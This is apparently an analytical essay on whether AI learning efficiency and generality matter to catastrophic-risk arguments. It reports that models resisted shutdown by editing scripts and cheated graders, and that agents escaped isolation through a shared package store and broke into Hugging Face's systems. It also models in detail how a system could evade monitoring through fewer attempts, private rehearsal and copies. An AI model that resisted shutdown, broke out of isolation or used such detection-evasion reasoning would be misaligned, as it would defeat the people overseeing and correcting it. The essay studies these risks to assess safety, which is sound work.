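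Developers also change several things between one model and the next. A newer model may have had more varied reinforcement learning, better graders, stricter safety training and a better method for keeping notes. If GPT-6.2 resisted shutdown less often than GPT-5, nobody could tell from this alone whether its faster learning contributed. The o3 checkpoints avoid part of this problem because they come from one run, but they had no safety training and so may not represent any model that the public uses.

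Another difficulty is that a model that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the testers want. In a different set of transcripts, Højmark and colleagues found models that took a stated conflict between grader and user to be a trap and chose the user for that reason. This is why they trained the beliefs into the models instead of putting them in the prompt. OpenAI researchers report that by the end of capability training, some models reasoned about graders and tests so elaborately that it was hard to say whether they believed they were in an alignment test. Shutdown tests that put everything in the prompt are more exposed to this problem. A model might resist because it thinks the shutdown is a puzzle to solve, or comply because it thinks it is being tested.

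Imitation of human text is the most serious confound for the shutdown results. Novels and films contain many machines that refuse to be switched off, and ordinary writing is full of people who protect themselves, finish what they started and study to satisfy an examiner. A model trained on such text could block a shutdown script because characters in its position tend to do so. Peer preservation fits this explanation well. Compliance in DeepMind's version without a competing task fits it less well, since a model that was only imitating rebellious machines would have had the same reason to resist there.

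The gridworld learners have the opposite weakness. They were not trained on text, so they can't be imitating anyone, but their designers built in the switch and a reason to disable it. Of these experiments, the o3 results come closest to avoiding both problems, but they concern satisfying a grader, not survival.

A cleaner shutdown experiment would vary whether staying on helps the model finish its task. The same model could receive the same shutdown message either in the middle of a task or just after finishing it, in a setting unlike anything in fiction. A model that reasons from means to ends should resist only in the first case, while one that is imitating a character should sometimes resist in both. Researchers could then run the test on models with low and high ARC-AGI-3 scores but the same safety training, which would separate the effect of learning efficiency from that of other differences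 between models.

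## How much generality it takes to overpower people

In Palisade's tests, a model that changed the shutdown script had succeeded, because the script could not respond. People could respond to a system that tried to take power from them by cutting its electricity, changing their passwords, warning one another or feeding it false information, and if one measure failed, they could try another. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise requires AI systems to win this kind of contest against more or less all of humanity. Generality seems to matter more here than anywhere else in the argument, because people who are losing keep creating situations that nobody prepared the systems for.

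A narrow system can fail when people find its weaknesses, as when ordinary players learned to beat OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, within days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can cope with 95 percent of the countermeasures people might try. If any failure stops it permanently, it has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent, chance of surviving 20 unrelated countermeasures. A system that copes with 99 percent has an 82 percent chance. But if the system has many copies and each failure stops only one, it can win with much less generality. How general it must be therefore depends partly on whether people can make its failures permanent.

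### Chollet's 2017 essay

Two years before he defined intelligence as learning efficiency, Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, and so on until AI far surpasses human abilities. Chollet argued that this could not happen, and several of his reasons also bear on whether a system could overpower people.

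He argued that all intelligence is specialized, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He thought that a mind depends on its body, its surroundings and its upbringing, and that most human problem-solving ability is in civilization's books, tools and institutions, outside any one brain. He therefore thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

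Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

### A theorem about every possible problem

Chollet's most formal argument uses the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. A rule that predicts the third flip will match the second is right in four of them, and so is every other rule for predicting the third flip from the first two.

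Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has little to do with the real world. The eight sequences are equally likely only in a world without patterns, where a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. Our world has patterns, and some predictors find more of them than others. One of these predictors is Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

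$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Before any flips, Laplace's rule predicts heads with probability 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it predicts heads with probability 5/6. Yudkowsky compares it with a predictor that always gives heads a 73 percent probability. If the coin does land heads 73 percent of the time, nothing beats the fixed predictor, but Laplace's rule gets close to 3/4 within about a dozen flips. If the coin has some other bias, only Laplace's rule adjusts to it.

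The table gives each predictor's total surprise, in bits, over 100 flips. A predictor scores 1 bit on a flip when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits when it gave it 1/4, so lower totals are better.

| Predictor | 50 heads in 100 | 73 heads in 100 | 7 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always says 73% | 117 | 84 | 179 |
| Laplace's rule | 103 | 87 | 41 |

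Someone who already knows a coin's bias can predict its flips better than Laplace's rule can. But the rule loses only 3 bits when there is nothing to learn, and it gains a lot when there is. A person is more general still. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip almost with certainty. The most general predictor Yudkowsky mentions is Solomonoff induction, which no computer could fully carry out. It favors simple explanations, as Legg and Hutter's formula favors simple environments, and can learn any pattern that a short program could produce.

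Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange. To overpower people, a system has to handle problems involving people and physics, and those problems have plenty of structure. But the coin-flip example shows only that generality comes in degrees. It doesn't show that one learner could become general enough to defeat humanity, or how much data it would need.

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, repeated the dispute in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that human intelligence only seems general, and that people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough moves in memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but said that brains and large AI models could in theory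 learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Those conditions matter in a contest, because a system that people are trying to stop would have limited time.

### Bodies, culture and AlphaGo Zero

Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain could survive for long in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky answered that the part of the brain that controls movement might resemble a predictor that always gives heads a 73 percent chance, in which case it could never adapt. Or it might resemble a Laplace learner that has already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73 percent but adjusts. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, its estimate is 13 percent and still falling. In either case, Yudkowsky expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly planes.

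Chollet's octopus example applies less to an AI system that acts through computers. Such a system acts by issuing commands and sending messages, and language models are trained on millions of examples of both. Chollet's point is stronger for physical work, such as repairing a generator, where text is a poor substitute for practice.

Chollet also observed that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't show how much a mind must take from culture, because children have always grown up among people, so human brains were never selected to develop without them. The question hardly matters for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If Chollet is right about culture, that training helps to explain why their abilities are so broad.

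Chollet's essay also argued that if brains determined problem-solving ability, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far better than any human in three days. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and beaten the masters, so the most that one person can do doesn't limit what one machine can do.

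AlphaGo Zero refutes that rule and shows that a system can make enormous gains without being generally intelligent. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could play both sides, so it could practice as much as needed. Breaking into computers is somewhat similar, since an intruder usually learns quickly whether an attempt worked. Holding an alliance together during a crisis is very different, because no simulator reproduces how governments and frightened people will react. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that narrow systems can become superhuman at tasks they can practice, but weak evidence that they could handle the rest of a struggle for power.

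### Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Katja Grace develops Chollet's point about civilization in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and from cooperating with them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be able to match what a whole society achieves.

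Yudkowsky thinks that comparing people tells us little about how much power intelligence brings, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Grace disagrees, because she thinks human ability varies widely. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst, and estimates of the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800. If human ability varies this much, the fact that clever people don't have more power suggests that intelligence brings only limited power. An IQ of 130 adds very roughly \$6,000 to \$18,500 to a person's expected yearly income.

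These comparisons are evidence against a lone genius taking over, but weaker evidence against a large number of AI systems doing so. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and coordinating. In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but points out that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. On this account, the systems' power depends on how much work they can do in total, and none of them has to be brilliant.

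Barak also thinks progress will continue to come mainly from people using their tools to build better tools, and he objects to treating algorithms as a new species. If he is right about the tools, a system trying to take power would face people with advanced AI of their own. Grace likewise argues that an advanced AI system should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. This defense works only if people can trust their tools. If most of the tools run on copies of the model that is trying to take power, they may share its goals.

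Whether AI abilities will grow explosively is a separate question that doesn't depend on generality. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but objects that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put in vastly more labor and money while each researcher's productivity fell eighteenfold. This is a serious objection to automatic, endless acceleration, but it is weaker if AI systems can do research, because running more copies is a cheap way to add researchers.

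### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, distinguishes superintelligence in Bostrom's sense from "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some tasks and far below human level at others. She calls both kinds "hyperintelligent." In her view, today's chatbots already have some savant-like skills and would have to become worse at them to resemble an ordinary person. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a warning sign might therefore be caught off guard.

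Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this with the idea of "strange intelligence". Unlike a familiar intelligence, which thinks as we do, a strange one combines abilities and inabilities in patterns we aren't used to, sometimes within a single field, so that a system with superhuman insight makes mistakes few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might be highly reliable and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They say such mistakes no more prove that a system lacks intelligence than optical illusions prove that people do. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in humans.

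Since they reject any single scale of intelligence, they would see no point in asking whether a strange system is above human level overall. The disempowerment premise raises a narrower question: whether a system's particular strengths could win despite its particular weaknesses. The answer depends on how the abilities combine. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, have a formula for this in their economic model of companies that employ people and AI systems. Their illustrative company needs two skills, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its competence is

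$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}.$$

This average, called the harmonic mean, penalizes weak points. An agent with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8, while an agent with 4 in both has a competence of 4.

If taking power required both hacking and persuasion, a system that scored 9 at hacking and 1 at persuasion would do worse than a person who scored 3 at each. If hacking alone were enough, the system's low persuasion score wouldn't matter. Carlsmith's advanced capability condition requires only that a system excel at some set of tasks that confer power, so a savant system could satisfy it.

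But people can change which skills are necessary. They could disconnect a power station's controls from the internet, and then an intruder would also have to persuade an employee or get someone into the building. Such countermeasures turn a task that needs one skill into one that needs several, which hurts a savant system more than a balanced one. But they take time, so a savant system has its best chance if it acts before people know what it is good at.

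### Which gaps people could exploit

A weakness helps defenders only if they can find it and the system can neither fix it nor work around it. OpenAI Five's weaknesses met these conditions. Players could experiment in game after game, the program didn't improve between games, and it couldn't do anything except play. A language model's poor arithmetic doesn't meet the last condition, because the model can use a calculator.

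Adversarial examples are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, though people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite procedures for producing them reliably, so defenders might be able to fool a hostile system's cameras. They would probably need the system itself, or a closely related one, to experiment on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also note that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people fail to see what it is up to. People could misjudge its weaknesses as well as its strengths, so defenders could waste effort on a weakness that doesn't matter.

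Dependence on people is a more useful weakness, since computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Grace adds that AI systems may have no money, legal rights, allies or reputation for honesty, all of which help people gain power. She knows of no reason to think an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh such disadvantages. One possible reason is that an AI system could buy or fake some of what it lacks. A system good at fraud can get money and use it to hire people who never learn who employs them. The dependence is hardest to escape where the work is physical and the workers know whom they are serving.

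### Copies and teams of specialists

A system with gaps could also get help from other systems. Blake Richards pointed out in an interview that society as a whole is good at both art and science because different people specialize in each. He accepted that AI systems could do the same but doubted that the result would count as general intelligence. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes says he would "absolutely 100%" call it that.

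Byrnes starts with an AI that can work things out as well as von Neumann could, and describes several ways to go further. It could copy itself, so that one copy hired staff while another chose a site for a factory. If it were bad at advertising, it could train another AI that resembled the advertising executive David Ogilvy. It could also think faster. Byrnes estimates that computer chips are ten million times as fast as the brain, so even an AI that was 100,000 times worse at running the brain's kind of computation in parallel would think 100 times faster than a person.

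This answers Richards's doubt about whether one system could do everything. It doesn't show that teams can replace a general mind, because Byrnes assumes one at the start. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues drop that assumption in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They propose that general ability may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills, each less general than a human. For example, a group of agents might produce a financial report that none of them could write alone, with one searching for company filings, another extracting the figures, a third analyzing the trends, and a coordinating agent assigning the work and combining the results.

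Suppose, using invented numbers, that each specialist can handle 30 percent of the situations people might create, and that the specialists' gaps are unrelated. The chance that at least one of ten can handle a given situation is then $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97 percent. Ten copies of one specialist can still handle only 30 percent, because they all have the same gaps. The team must also send each problem to the right member. If it does so 80 percent of the time, its success rate falls to about 78 percent. A team therefore needs less generality than a single mind would, but either a coordinator or the members still need a broad ability to recognize kinds of problems. Tomašev and colleagues think that patchwork systems might manage without a central coordinator if agents could find and hire one another.

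In Imas and colleagues' model, a coder with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with the reverse. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI with 4 in both skills beats either person alone but loses to the team, and adding copies of the AI doesn't help because their average stays at 4. A diverse human team can therefore outperform an AI that is better than any one of its members, at least until the AI's competence exceeds 5.

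Yudkowsky thinks human minds combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. But the game was a hard case for teamwork because every player contributed the same skill to a single decision, whereas people resisting an AI system could divide the work.

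Coordination limits AI teams too. In the model of Imas and colleagues, the most productive size for a team is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1,$$

where $c$ is the members' average ability to coordinate. The best size is 6 when $c$ is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95. Once $c$ is above 1, larger teams are always more productive per member. Imas and colleagues regard it as an open question whether and when AI will pass that point. They cite research from 2025 in which teams of language models failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, largely because agents lost information when passing work along or failed to check it properly. In another study, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation among agents.

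But AI teams have advantages that human teams lack. Copies of a model can give each other their complete working notes, and Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinating agent could in principle talk to every member directly, without layers of managers.

Imas and colleagues describe what poorly coordinated agents did during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area for software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on the same false beliefs about how the tests would grade them, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned work. It was also a partial success at overpowering people, since the agents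 got around a barrier meant to keep them apart and caused serious trouble despite their false beliefs. They were still very far from defeating a society that was trying to stop them.

The incident also raises the question of what goals a team of agents would have. Disempowering humanity would take sustained effort toward a common end. Copies of one model probably share the same goals, but they also have the same gaps in ability. Specialists from different developers can make up for one another's gaps, but they may have different goals or report one another to their owners. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a highly integrated group could have motives that none of its members has, as a company can. If so, testing each agent separately might miss a dangerous goal. It might also miss dangerous abilities, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork system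 arrives.

The comparison with companies can also be reassuring. Grace observes that much of the argument for catastrophic risk applies to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. Someone who worries more about AI teams has to explain the difference. One possible difference is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. An AI team that needed people for physical work would face the same check, but it would be weaker if each person did only a small part of the job, since a technician who replaces a failed server, for example, may be unable to tell what the server is for.

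## Whether defining intelligence as learning efficiency removes the risk or raises the threshold

Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency, and a system needs to learn quickly when its opponents keep changing the situation. His definition therefore seems to give critics a simple reply to the argument for catastrophic risk. If AI systems have hardly any intelligence in this sense, perhaps they can't be the dangerous agents that the argument describes.

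### Chollet's view of the danger

Chollet discussed the risk in a November 2024 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). According to the episode notes, MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), he thinks that real intelligence is the ability to handle new situations, and that language models, which mostly memorize and match patterns, have "near-zero intelligence." He doesn't share the apocalyptic worries of some AI researchers. He argues that intelligence is a tool for turning information into useful models, that it isn't dangerous in itself, and that what matters is how people choose to use it.

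These two opinions don't support each other. If intelligence isn't what makes a system dangerous, the danger would have to come from what the system can do and what it is trying to do, so a lack of intelligence wouldn't make it safe. In Chollet's terms, what a system can do is its skill, and OpenAI Five had a great deal of skill at Dota 2 but very little intelligence.

The comparison with a tool fits intelligence as Chollet defines it. His formula measures how efficiently a system learns, not what it wants, so a high score doesn't imply a wish for power. Bostrom would agree. But AI agents can use tools too. An engineer can use a detailed model of a city's electrical grid to prevent a blackout, and a saboteur can use it to cause one. In both cases a person chooses the goal. An AI agent with access to the grid's controls can use the same model, but people only partly determine its goal, because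 training doesn't always produce the objective that developers intended.

Chollet's "near-zero" described the models of 2024. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, has since recorded scores at or near 100 percent for the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, so by a measure like his, they now learn some unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do. He is also trying to build the ability he found missing. He co-founded a company called Ndea, and his website lists among his main interests algorithms "capable of autonomous abstraction," which he equates with general intelligence.

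### Replacing "intelligence" with "competence at achieving goals"

We can test how much the argument depends on the word "intelligence" by replacing it with "competence at achieving goals."

The orthogonality thesis then becomes the claim that more or less any level of competence at achieving goals could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. This rewording loses nothing, because by "intelligence" Bostrom already meant skill at means-end reasoning. Competence can be specific to one goal, since a chess engine trained to win would be bad at losing, but the argument needs only that a system with almost any goal could be very good at achieving *that* goal.

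The instrumental convergence thesis fares worse when "competent" replaces "intelligent". "Many competent agents will pursue survival and resources" is false of chess engines, which are extremely competent and pursue neither. Bostrom's phrase "many intelligent agents" implied that the agents know about the world in which survival and resources matter. Without the word "intelligent", the thesis needs an explicit assumption about the breadth of the agents' knowledge.

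Carlsmith's six premises need little rewriting, because his capability condition already concerns performance at tasks that confer power. Rewriting them is still a useful way to check what else each premise assumes.

The incentives premise is about what people will pay for. A company that wants its accounts done correctly cares how many training examples the system needed only if that raises the price. Efficient learning would make a system easier to adapt to each customer's software, which would strengthen the incentive, but the incentive exists without it.

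A slow learner would, if anything, be harder to align. In CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there. Once its trainers noticed, a fast learner might drop the habit after a few levels with the coin somewhere else, while a slow one might need thousands. If AI systems learn inefficiently, as a critic may argue, then their mistakes will probably take a lot of training to correct.

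Power-seeking requires a system to represent whatever stands in its way, but it doesn't seem to require efficient learning, since the experiments found shutdown resistance and cheating in models that learned unfamiliar games very poorly. Disempowerment depends more on learning, because the people the system is trying to defeat will look for situations it can't handle. The last premise, that losing control of the future would be a catastrophe, is a judgment about value and makes no claim about ability.

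| Step | Breadth | Learning efficiency | Reflection on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Enough to represent the goal | Not needed | Not needed |
| Instrumental convergence | Enough to represent threats, resources and ways to affect them | Not needed | Not needed |
| Possibility | Tasks that confer power, and how people and institutions respond | Only for tasks that training can't cover | Not needed |
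| Incentives | Enough for the work that buyers want done | Helps, but not needed | Not needed |
| Alignment difficulty | Enough to have goals about the outside world | Not needed; may make correction easier | Not needed; could weaken the premise |
| Power-seeking | Enough to represent the people who could intervene | Not needed | Not needed; could weaken the premise |
| Disempowerment | More than any other step | Needed where attempts are visible or the system can't repeat them | Not needed |
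| Catastrophe | None | None | None; could weaken the premise |

No step in the argument requires a system to reflect on its goals. Reflection appears in the table only because it might weaken a premise, if it reliably led systems toward decent goals, or toward goals so good that people needn't regret losing control. So a critic who says that AI doesn't reflect on its goals removes a possible objection to the argument. Müller and Cannon, who expect a general intelligence to reflect, accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

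Breadth of knowledge matters at nearly every step, but the amount needed varies widely. To protect itself, a system needs to know about only one switch and one person, while to disempower humanity it needs to know how governments work. Learning efficiency seems necessary only near the end, and only in some conditions.

### A definition and a factual claim

The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* takes its headline from Chollet's complaint about his colleagues, "They're confusing skill and intelligence." If the two are distinct, we shouldn't infer that a system is intelligent because it is skilled, or that it is unskilled because it isn't intelligent.

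Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency doesn't by itself show that the argument for catastrophic risk excludes current AI. Current AI has almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense, and the risk argument is about highly intelligent AI, but "intelligence" means learning efficiency in the first claim and competence in the second. Müller and Cannon accuse proponents of the risk argument of the same kind of equivocation. A system that learns inefficiently could still be competent enough to do harm, just as a forklift could crush someone's foot even if it had no strength under a definition of strength as how fast muscle grows with exercise.

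Even so, perhaps no system can become competent enough to be dangerous unless it learns efficiently. That is an empirical claim, so redefining intelligence can't establish it. It would need evidence, such as broad systems repeatedly failing at long, contested tasks because they learned too slowly.

Evidence that the argument applies only to systems above some level of learning efficiency wouldn't refute it. The next questions would be what that level is and how far away it is. A critic who accepts this is forecasting when AI will become dangerous.

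### Skill that developers can buy

The main reason to doubt that dangerous competence requires efficient learning is Chollet's own point that developers can give a system skill through prior knowledge and training data. Such a system has a lower intelligence score but still has the skill it needs to be dangerous.

Two systems might each break into nine out of ten test networks, one after reading fifty reports of past break-ins and the other after practicing on five million simulated networks. The first would score far higher on Chollet's formula, but both would be equally dangerous to a hospital whose network resembles the test networks. The danger from each would differ if the hospital installed something unlike anything in the simulations.

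How much skill developers can give a system through more training depends on how easily it can get experience at the task. Hacking is easy to practice, while a struggle between governments is almost impossible to rehearse. Other tasks on Carlsmith's list fall in between. For persuasion, conversations are plentiful, but it can take months to find out whether someone who agreed went on to act. In scientific research, a computer can check a proof in seconds, while a drug trial takes years.

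People also get little practice at war and politics. Most of what generals know about strategy comes from history, exercises and the experience of others. A language model has read much of the same history. It may use that history less well, but the human strategists it has to match are also short of practice.

### What each attempt costs

A system that learns efficiently also gives others fewer chances to catch it, an advantage that benchmark scores don't show because nobody is trying to catch the learner in a test. In an invented example, two AI systems meet an obstacle that neither has seen before, such as a procedure for approving payments. The slow learner needs 10,000 attempts to get past it, and the fast learner needs 10.

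If an attempt takes an hour, one copy of the slow learner would need well over a year. But a thousand copies that try different things and share their results would each make 10 attempts and finish in 10 hours, as fast as one copy of the fast learner. This estimate favors the slow learner, since simultaneous attempts can't build on one another. Still, anyone with enough computers can eliminate much of the delay.

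Copies can't close the gap in exposure. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that somebody notices any given attempt. The chance that $n$ attempts all go unnoticed is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

If $q$ is 1 percent, the fast learner gets through its 10 attempts unnoticed about 90 percent of the time. For the slow learner, which makes 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 2 in $10^{44}$. Splitting those attempts among a thousand copies doesn't change the chance, because the total is the same.

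| Chance that someone notices an attempt | Fast learner (10 attempts) stays unnoticed | Slow learner (10,000 attempts) stays unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 90% |

Only the product $qn$ matters, so learning a thousand times faster helps the system as much as monitoring that is a thousand times worse. To have an even chance of escaping notice, a system must succeed within about $0.69/q$ attempts, which is 69 attempts when $q$ is 1 percent and 6,900 when it is 1 in 10,000. How efficiently a system must learn to be dangerous therefore depends on how well people monitor it.

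Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that the company's current models are safe to use. For reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, that the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that the company would then act. A model that learned faster would need fewer attempts, which would weaken the first step. Anthropic treats irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, separately. A single success might be enough to cause such a harm, and it would then be too late to catch the next attempt.

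The example leaves out two things that favor the slow learner. First, an organization can notice an attempt without stopping it, and most see so many failed logins that they investigate few of them. Second, the system may be able to rehearse in private. If a bank uses commercial security software, a system with money can buy the same software and make 9,999 of its attempts on its own copy, so the bank would see only the last one. The system can't rehearse against anything it can't copy, such as the habits of a particular security officer.

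Learning quickly doesn't help with obstacles that allow only one attempt. If one mistake leads the owners to disconnect every copy, a system that needs 10 attempts fails just as one that needs 10,000 does. To succeed, a system has to be right the first time, either because it can work out the answer from what it already knows or because its training happened to include it. Chollet would count only the first as intelligence, but the owners couldn't tell which had happened.

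### Long plans and unfamiliar situations

Skeptics can reply that this overstates the importance of single obstacles, because taking control from humanity would be a very long undertaking, and long undertakings always run into things nobody prepared for. Chollet has written that general intelligence exists to deal with novelty and uncertainty, which he thinks make up our lives. However much skill a system gains from built-in knowledge or training data, that skill covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

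This argument is serious, given the numbers from the payments example. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and 1 step in 100 presents a new obstacle, so the system meets about 10 obstacles. The slow learner needs 100,000 attempts to get past them, and the fast learner needs 100. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being noticed, the slow learner has no realistic chance of avoiding notice, and the fast learner avoids it only 37 percent of the time. On these figures, a system that learned no faster than the fast learner would usually fail, so the skeptic can say that the threshold for a real takeover is higher still.

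Current systems appear to do worse on long and loosely defined work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

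But broader training lowers the skeptic's figure of 1 new obstacle in 100 steps, because more of what the system meets will resemble something it has seen. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing all 1,000 steps without meeting anything new is 37 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 90 percent. A slow learner trained that broadly usually wouldn't need to learn anything during the plan. Broad training can therefore substitute for learning efficiency as long as the world stays roughly as it was in training.

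A system also has some choice of plan, so one that is good at fraud and bad at diplomacy can prefer plans that need fraud. If a step is really new, the system can pay a person to work it out or use another AI system that learns faster. Chollet's formula scores each learner separately, but a slow learner that uses faster ones benefits from their learning.

Length alone doesn't defeat current systems either. METR (2026) reports that agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. This is good evidence against the view that models fail at all long tasks. It is weaker evidence about their ability to take power, because a program doesn't change its behavior to thwart the agent copying it, as human opponents could.

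The skeptic's argument still applies because a takeover would face opponents, and no amount of earlier training can eliminate novel steps while people are deliberately creating new ones. Learning efficiency would therefore matter least during the early, quiet part of a takeover and most after people had begun to resist.

Nobody has measured this directly. A useful experiment would put agents with similarly broad abilities but different learning efficiency into a simulated company network. Halfway through, human defenders would replace part of the security system with something unlike any publicly known system. If the slow learners did as well as the fast ones until the change and then did much worse, the result would support the skeptic. If they recovered by looking things up or trying many approaches in parallel, the skeptic's threshold would be hard to defend.

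Even if the skeptic is right that only systems that learn efficiently are dangerous, this is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because it reassures only as long as AI systems learn inefficiently. Anyone who relies on it now has to argue that the leading models' ARC-AGI-3 results come from something narrower than the learning that would make them dangerous. There is a fair case for that, since the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no opponents, but it leaves a much smaller gap between current models and dangerous ones than near-zero intelligence would.

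### How evaluators judge current systems

Evaluators assess whether particular models are dangerous today without first defining general intelligence. In its risk report on its models as of July 15, 2026, Anthropic's central claim is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's methods of overseeing them. This is competence at a particular set of tasks, and a model could have it without being general in any sense the critics accept.

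In October, METR researchers examined Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

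Limited capability is likely to stop being a reason to call a model safe sooner than the other possible reasons. If a model is safe because it doesn't want power, a more capable successor trained in the same way might also be safe, but it might not be if the original was safe only because it couldn't get power. Jurkovic and colleagues also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public version of the report. In the payments example, weaker monitoring means a lower $q$, which lets slower learners go unnoticed for longer.

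Several of METR's assessments rest partly on the models' limited capabilities. METR (2025) gave this as one reason that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought that Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish this. METR was persuaded instead by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. In that case, waiting for a system that can do everything by itself would be too late.

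Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, again found the catastrophic risk low. But this time METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

None of these reviews shows whether slow learning holds the models back, which the skeptic needs to know. Misreading an instruction and choosing a poor measure of success could both be failures to adapt to something new, as Chollet might say, or they could be gaps in judgment that more varied training would fill.

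Inability is also becoming harder to demonstrate. METR couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its existing tasks, and said it would need to develop additional hard ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."
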